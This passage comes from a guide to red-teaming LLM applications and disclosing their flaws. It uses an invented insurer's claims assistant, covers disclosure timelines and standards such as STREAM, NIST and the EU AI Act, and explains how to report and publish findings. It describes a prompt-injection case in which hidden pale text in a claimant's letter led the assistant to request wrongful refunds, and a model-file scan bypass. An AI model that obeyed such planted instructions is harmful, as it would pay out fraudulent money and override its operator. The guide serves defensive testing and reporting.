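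4. **Agree dates.** The two sides settle when the owner will reply, when a repair is due and when the testers may publish. They also agree what happens if the owner goes silent or attacks begin early. Some laws set their own reporting deadlines, which a private agreement can't extend.
5. **Retest.** The testers run the original attack again along with new variations, because a developer may have blocked only the wording in the report.
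6. **Publish.** They name the affected versions, the repair and any temporary protection, and hold back details that would mainly help an attacker until users have had time to update.

Two disclosures about model files followed roughly this course. JFrog gives the main dates for PickleScan and Mascellino those for Diffusers.

| | PickleScan | Diffusers |
|---|---|---|
| Finder reports the flaws | 29 June 2025 | 19 March 2026, for the first two |
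| Maintainers release a repair | 2 September 2025, after 65 days | 1 May 2026, after 43 days |
| Public database entries appear | September 2025 | May 2026 |
| Finder publishes a full account | 2 December 2025, 91 days after the repair | 27 July 2026, 87 days after the repair |

In both cases users had about three months to update before the full account appeared, but attackers may not have had to wait that long. JFrog explained how to reproduce the file-extension flaw in a database entry on 21 September, 19 days after the repair. Anyone can also see where the fault in an open-source program was by comparing the versions before and after the repair. The insurer should therefore update when the repair comes out rather than wait for the news coverage.

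### Flaw reports, bounties and legal protection

A tester who finds a flaw in one LLM may not know how many others share it. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) present a proposal by 34 specialists to address this. They argue that similar systems often have the same flaw, but many researchers tell only one developer or don't report it at all.

One proposal is a standard AI flaw report that would identify the system and the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. For faulty output, the report should also state how often the output occurs for relevant prompts. CVSS doesn't capture this frequency, which would help a developer tell a common failure from one strange reply.

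The proposal would also give testers legal protection, known as a safe harbour. A company's terms may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, bans that could cover much of an honest tester's work. The company would promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that the tester broke its rules for research. This promise is valuable, but it wouldn't necessarily bind a prosecutor or another company whose data the tester reached.

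A disclosure coordination centre would pass each report to everyone who might need to act, including developers, model hubs and application makers. It would set a delay before publication and handle requests to extend it. Companies would also expand their bounties beyond security flaws to cover safety and trustworthiness problems.

Two companies that run bug-bounty platforms support the proposal, and both would probably gain business if developers adopted it. Cohen and Sherrets back it for HackerOne in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, and one of the 34 specialists wrote in its favour for Bugcrowd. People from Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face also contributed to the proposal, but that doesn't commit their employers to it. There is little public evidence that developers have adopted the whole package.

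Direct objections from developers are also hard to find, though some of their policies are narrower than the proposal. Microsoft's severity guide treats system prompt extraction as out of scope and harmful content as separate from security flaws. NVIDIA's policy for Model Optimizer offers public thanks for a useful report but no payment. A company might reasonably worry that a wider bounty would bring thousands of reports, each about a single bad reply. A shared centre would also be an attractive target for attackers because it would hold details of many unfixed flaws.

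The insurer can use the report format without waiting for a centre. Its report to the LLM's developer would give the LLM's exact version, the six refunds in 149 attempts, and separate success rates for the other tools. It would also state that the payment check stopped the refunds without changing the LLM's behaviour, so that other companies could add a similar check before the developer has a fix.

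## Writing the report and meeting standards and law

The hypothetical insurer sends the LLM's developer a report on one fault, but its own staff need a report on the whole exercise. The engineers will use it to repair the faults, the director of claims to decide whether to turn the refund tool back on, and next year's testers to repeat the work. Most of these readers won't have watched the testing, so they will know only what the testers wrote down.

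### What the report should contain

| Part of the report | Why readers need it | Example from the invented insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact versions and settings | Nobody can repeat a test on an unknown system, and an update may change the result | Hashes of the LLM's files, the system prompt and the intake script; a list of the filters that were on |
| Threat model | A fault matters more if a likely attacker can reach it | A claimant who can send letters but can't see the system prompt |
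| Access and effort | Failing after an hour means less than failing after three weeks with inside knowledge | Three weeks on the staging copy; one tester saw the system prompt |
| Methods | Readers can work out which kinds of attack the team might have missed | Handwritten letters, garak and an attacking model |
| Goals tried without success | Otherwise readers can't tell a failed attack from one that nobody tried | No tester obtained a refund above £500 |
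| Attempts and successes | A count of successes means little without the number of attempts | Six refunds from 149 letters |
| The judge and its errors | A poor judge can make a system look much safer or more dangerous than it is | On 150 labelled replies, the privacy judge caught 90% of disclosures and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless replies |
| Severity | Engineers need to know what to repair first | High, with the name and version of the scale |
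| Fix, owner and date | A fault that belongs to nobody may stay in the system | The payments team adds a check by Friday |
| Retest | The repair may block only the attack in the report | The same 149 letters, sent again |
| Limits | Readers may otherwise assume that the testers covered everything | Nobody tested a stolen customer account |

Testers are most likely to leave out the goals they didn't achieve, because a failed attack doesn't feel like a result. The report should also explain how each attack failed. For instance, it should list the first planted letters, which were too pale to scan, separately from the 143 later ones that the software could read but produced no refund.

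*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. Developers would state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. The insurer's equivalent is the director's limit of one wrongful refund in 100 attempts. The report should give that limit and the date she signed it, so readers can see that nobody changed it after the results came in.

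They also want to know how long people had to interpret the results before the model's release, and whether anyone notably disagreed about what the results meant. If the insurer's report arrives on Friday and the launch is on Monday, the director has probably already decided. If one tester thinks the refund tool should stay off and the others don't, she should hear about it.

The report should describe any changes to the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which turned a published set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols into open questions to make the test harder and more realistic. That may have improved the test, but outsiders can't interpret the score unless they know what changed.

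The Japan AI Safety Institute has the people affected review a draft before the testers prepare the final version. The review can catch mistakes, such as the testers wrongly thinking a filter was on. The manager in charge of the claims assistant should be able to correct facts and add a reply, but not remove a finding or change a count.

### Two model findings

The two findings below show how the insurer might write up a fault in its handling of model files and a fault in its LLM application. All the details are invented.

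> **Finding 1 (high severity): the intake check approves model files after a failed scan.** The testers submitted a harmless pickled classifier that they had cut short so that PickleScan couldn't finish reading it. PickleScan returned code 2, meaning that the scan failed, but the intake script (revision 41) rejects a file only on code 1, so it approved the classifier. The script follows a fixed rule, so one attempt proves the fault. A malicious file that stops the scanner could pass in the same way and run commands on a server that can open customers' letters. The attacker would need an employee to submit the file, but wouldn't need access to the insurer's network. The testers didn't use any malicious code. On 9 November the platform team changed the script to approve a file only on code 0. In a retest the next day, the script rejected the shortened file and accepted an intact copy. The intake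 log shows that the script had also approved two older models after failed scans. The platform team has taken both off the servers but still has to scan them. The fix won't help if PickleScan finishes a scan but misses something dangerous.

> **Finding 2: hidden text in a customer's letter triggers refunds. Severity: high (7.8 on AIVSS 0.8).** A claimant with an ordinary account posts a letter with a paragraph in pale print, which tells the assistant that he has overpaid. The testers spent a day finding a wording that worked on the staging copy, then sent 149 variations of it. Six produced a wrongful refund of £480, a success rate of 4.0% (95% interval: 1.9% to 8.5%). The testers counted refunds in the test ledger, so the result doesn't depend on an LLM judge. The message filter was on, but it doesn't check letters. To fix the problem, the application now compares every refund request with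 the payment records. When the testers sent the same 149 letters again, the LLM requested seven refunds and the application rejected them all. The new check also rejected all 500 wrongful requests that the testers sent straight to it. The interval treats the letters as independent, although they are variations of one wording, and another wording might succeed more often. The LLM still follows some of the hidden instructions, so the insurer must protect any new tool separately. The payments team will repeat the test whenever the LLM or system prompt changes.

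The two older models in the first finding are easy to overlook. Repairing the script protects the insurer from future files but not from those the script has already approved. Whenever testers find a flaw in a check, they should ask what it might have missed before the repair.

In the second finding, the 500 direct requests matter because the retest used the new check only seven times. A check that failed at random on 35% of requests would still have about a 5% chance of rejecting seven in a row. None of the 149 letters produced a refund, which is better evidence, but it shows only that the true refund rate is probably below 2%, while the director's limit is 1%. The testers would need 299 letters without a refund to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that limit. Sending requests straight to the check is quicker. The requests should vary in amount, type of claim and payment history,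 because ordinary code always gives the same answer to the same request. An engineer should also read the code.

### Versions for engineers, managers and the public

To reproduce a fault, the engineers need the full letter, the text the LLM received, the tool calls, the settings and the file hashes. These belong in an appendix with restricted access, because they also amount to instructions for an attack. The testers should remove any real customer's data before saving these records.

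The director of claims needs two pages at most. They should start with the decision she has to make, which is whether to turn the refund tool back on, and then give the testers' recommendation, the amount an attacker could still gain, and the most serious gaps in the testing. She also needs the number of attempts and successes, since "the assistant sometimes obeyed hidden instructions" could describe a rate of 1% or 60%.

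A public account could be shorter still:

> We tested whether hidden text in a letter could make our assistant issue a refund. It did so in six of 149 attempts on a test system that held no real money. We then added a check against our payment records and repeated the test, and the assistant issued no refunds.

The account should distinguish failures that testers caused from failures that customers experienced. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a guide from an association of technology companies, makes this distinction for harmful output. The insurer can truthfully write that the six refunds involved no real customers. It would have to search the old letters and payment records before claiming that nobody had ever used the trick on the live service.

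Shorter versions of the report tend to lose its qualifications. For example, "six of 149" becomes "rare", and a repair that nobody has retested becomes "fixed". One tester should therefore check every claim in the short versions against the full report before release.

### What the guidance documents ask for

No law or regulator requires the insurer to use any of the guidance below, and some of it is still in draft.

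OWASP asks testers to record every vulnerability, exploitation method and weakness, and to summarise them in reports with clear steps for repair. It also recommends discussing lessons learned after the exercise and retesting after each fix. The Japan AI Safety Institute gives similar advice, from analysing the results to following up on the repairs. It also provides sample documents, which would help a first-time team with a member who reads Japanese.

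For guidance on statistics, the insurer could look to NIST's AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmarks. NIST published an initial draft on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The draft recommends giving a confidence interval or standard error with each score and making no claims beyond what the benchmark was designed to measure, according to Smith's summary in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026). NIST's generative AI profile, AI 600-1, is also voluntary. It suggests ways to manage risks across an organisation and isn't a template for a test report.

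The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of government bodies that work on AI evaluation. Its ten members include the UK, the US, Japan and the EU. In July 2026, its *Best Practice* (2026) still referred readers to the January draft of AI 800-2. The network's own advice also concerns automated tests, and it excludes both red teaming and the interpretation of results. Some of it is still useful to the insurer, such as the advice to check an automated judge against people on a representative sample, and to record every change to the test with the reason and the effect on the results.

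Official guidance on measurement is therefore most developed for benchmarks, perhaps because they are easier to standardise than the work of an expert who spends a day rewording a letter without a fixed protocol. But once she has found a wording and sent 149 variations of it, the advice on intervals and judges also applies to her results.

STREAM has the most detailed checklist of the documents here. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and added a three-page template for developers. The criteria fall into six groups:

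| Group in STREAM | What the insurer could take from it |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The attacker, the result that would change a decision, and one example of an attack and reply |
| Construction and scoring of the test | The number of goals, and how often the judge agreed with people |
| Elicitation (how the testers got the model to do its best) | The exact version, the safeguards that were on, and how the testers developed their attacks |
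| The model's performance | Results with uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| A comparison point | How often a human clerk makes the same mistake |
| Interpretation | What evidence would overturn the conclusion |

The comparison with people needs the most adaptation. In a test of biological knowledge, a developer might compare the model with trained scientists. The insurer could instead give its clerks similar refund requests and count how many wrongful ones they approve. If clerks approved 2%, the assistant's original 4% would look worse than ordinary practice, but not far worse. The comparison wouldn't be conclusive, because a claimant can repeat a successful trick on the assistant at any hour, while a clerk may become suspicious. Under STREAM, an insurer without time for this comparison can explain why it was omitted and offer another reference point.

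McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard to assess how well a developer reports a test, so a bad test can still get a good score. For example, the insurer could choose its 149 letters badly and still describe them in full detail. The checklist also does not cover repairs or retests, but the insurer can take those items from OWASP. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the checklist to three developers' reports from the spring of 2025, and the insurer could do the same with the report on any LLM it is considering buying.

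### Standards in preparation

Companies that want a formal international standard for red teaming will have to wait. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (TS 42119-7) is supposed to cover how to plan and run a red-team exercise and report the findings, for all types of AI system. The project entered the responsible committee's work programme on 15 April 2025. In August 2026 the German standards body DIN still listed it as an approved work item, an early stage with no finished text to follow.

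Two related documents are further along. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), on sale since November 2025, explains how to apply an existing series of software-testing standards to AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* would suit the claims assistant well, since it concerns systems that take a text prompt and produce text. It covers red teaming, the interpretation of results and documentation. A working group has prepared a draft, but the draft builds on Part 7 and may have to change as Part 7 develops.

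NIST is also drafting templates for the documents that AI companies publish. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) gives 16 September 2026 as the deadline for comments. After further rounds, NIST plans to hand the text to a standards organisation.

Until these documents are final, the insurer should be wary of any supplier's claim to have tested a product "to ISO/IEC 42119-7". The supplier may have followed sensible practices, but nobody can certify a product against an unfinished standard. The insurer should ask for the test report instead.

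### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce that risk. These are models whose high-impact capabilities could significantly affect the EU market, or cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, although the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions special rules for models that were on the market before then.

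The duty is binding, but a developer can choose how to show that it complies. It can follow the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), though this isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Under the EU AI Act, it can also use a harmonised European standard, which gives it a presumption of compliance with the duties that the standard covers. A developer that does neither must show the Commission that it has its own adequate means of complying.

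A company that signs the Code must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, it can allow up to 15 business days more, but the company must supply an interim report straight away. The report has to include, among other things:

- all the evaluation results that bear on systemic risk, and how the company ran and scored the tests
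- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the reasons why the company considers the risk acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- any available reports from independent evaluators, within the limits of confidentiality

Random samples stop a company from showing only its best examples, but five are too few to reliably reveal a rare failure. If the insurer's testers drew five of the 149 letters at random, they would have only about a 19% chance of including any of the six successes. The Code also requires any particular record that materially affects the understanding of a risk, which partly makes up for the small sample.

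The company must keep its evaluation records for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. A companion chapter from the European Commission (2025) confirms that this part of the Code covers the Act's extra documentation duties for models with systemic risk. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the Model Report at least every six months. Smaller companies may give less detail.

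These duties apply to the developer of a model, and the Code's safety chapter excludes AI systems built on a model. The insurer therefore doesn't have to write a Model Report for its claims assistant. If the insurer serves only UK customers, the EU Act probably doesn't apply to the assistant. Other laws still apply, particularly those on customers' personal data, and a disclosure of medical records could create duties unrelated to AI.

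However, the insurer may benefit from the developer's duties, because the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that intend to build systems with them. The developer of the insurer's open-weight LLM might be exempt under an exception for some free and open-source models, but the insurer can still ask for the information.

These texts barely cover model files. The duty to conduct adversarial testing concerns the model's risks and doesn't mention harmful code in a file. The Code's list of contents for a Model Report includes measures to protect the model from theft, but not file formats or scans. STREAM's list includes the exact model version, but not a hash or scan result. A developer could therefore meet every item on both lists while publishing its model as a pickle file. The insurer should ask its suppliers separately for the file format, the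 hashes and a signature.

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) put its draft cybersecurity standard for AI systems, prEN 18282, out for formal comment in May 2026. It isn't a harmonised standard yet, so following it gives no presumption of compliance.

Companies that develop or sell AI in the United States also have to check state law. Illinois, New York and California each have their own rules, so a company needs legal advice on whether it is covered, what it must report and from what date.

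| Document | Status | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's red-teaming guide | Voluntary | Companies that build or use generative AI |
| Japan AI Safety Institute's guide | Voluntary | Developers and providers of systems that contain an LLM |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Voluntary | Organisations that manage the risks of generative AI |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, January 2026; voluntary | People who run automated benchmarks |
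| STREAM | Voluntary | Developers who report chemical and biological tests |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | In preparation; no finished text in August 2026 | People who red team any AI system |
| prEN 18282 | Draft, out for comment since May 2026 | Cybersecurity of AI systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding since 2 August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary | The same providers |

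### How much to publish

Even under the EU's rules, the public sees much less than the regulator. The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the company may remove anything from it that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

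McCaslin and colleagues argue for publishing more, because outsiders can find mistakes in a test only if they know how it worked, and because companies have hidden bad results before. They cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. AI developers could mislead readers more subtly, for instance by publishing results only for a model with all its safeguards on, although a new jailbreak might later get past them.

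Publishing test results helps customers hold a company accountable more than it helps them compare companies. If the insurer publishes its six refunds from 149 letters, customers can ask what it did about them and whether next year's result is better. They can't conclude that a rival with two refunds from 149 letters is safer, because the rival's testers may have been less skilled or spent an hour on the wording instead of a day. A shared checklist such as STREAM would let readers see these differences but wouldn't remove them.

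The main objection to publishing details is that they help attackers, which is truer of some details than others. The working paragraph from the planted letter would help a dishonest claimant at any insurer with a similar assistant, but from the success rate he would learn only that such letters sometimes work. The hash of a malicious model file helps other companies find copies, and an attacker learns almost nothing from it. The list of what nobody tested is a harder decision. Customers need to know that the tests had limits, but an exact list would show criminals where to look. The insurer could give the full list to its board and tell the public in general terms that the tests didn't cover stolen accounts.

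McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving details that are too dangerous to publish to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and including that party's statement in the report. This is better than asking readers to trust the company, but the statement has to explain what the third party saw and whether it agreed with the conclusions, not just confirm that it received the results. A government institute is unlikely to have time for a medium-sized insurer, which could use its outside specialist or auditor instead.

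Publishing results may also hurt the companies that test most thoroughly. The Tech Coalition points out that a higher number of harmful outputs may come from wider testing or better detection. It also notes that 500 harmful outputs mean something very different in 1,000 attempts (a 50% rate) than in ten million (0.005%). If journalists and regulators look only at the count, companies have a reason to test less or withhold their results.

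The Tech Coalition represents the companies whose failures people would be counting, and a company could use its argument to excuse any bad result. But the argument can be tested. Suppose that the insurer finds 12 successful attacks in 400 attempts this year and 31 in 2,000 next year. It says that the assistant has improved and that its testers have become better at their job. To check this, the testers run both years' attacks on both versions of the assistant:

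| | This year's assistant | Next year's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| This year's 400 attempts | 12 successes | 5 successes |
| Next year's 1,600 new attempts | 41 successes | 26 successes |

The newer assistant does better on both sets, so the rise from 12 to 31 comes from the extra testing. If the new attacks had succeeded 26 times on the newer version and only 10 times on the older one, the insurer's explanation would have been wrong. The insurer can make this comparison only if it keeps a working copy of the old assistant, including its LLM, system prompt and filters. If a company rents its LLM, the supplier may have withdrawn the old version.

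A company may sue outside testers or close their accounts. Companies that sign the EU Code promise not to retaliate against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. This promise applies only to evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service, misusing customers' data or using their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication beyond 30 business days after the company learns of the findings.

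This helps testers, but it may not protect someone who tests a public chatbot without asking, because the promise appears in a passage about evaluators the company has given access. Thirty business days, or about six weeks, may also be too short for some repairs, such as PickleScan's, which took 65 days. The Code allows a longer delay in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase a systemic risk.

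The insurer has little reason to keep its planted-letter result secret now that the payment check works. It can publish the counts, the repair and the retest, and share the letter's wording privately with the LLM's developer. It can leave the two unscanned models out of the public report until someone has checked them.
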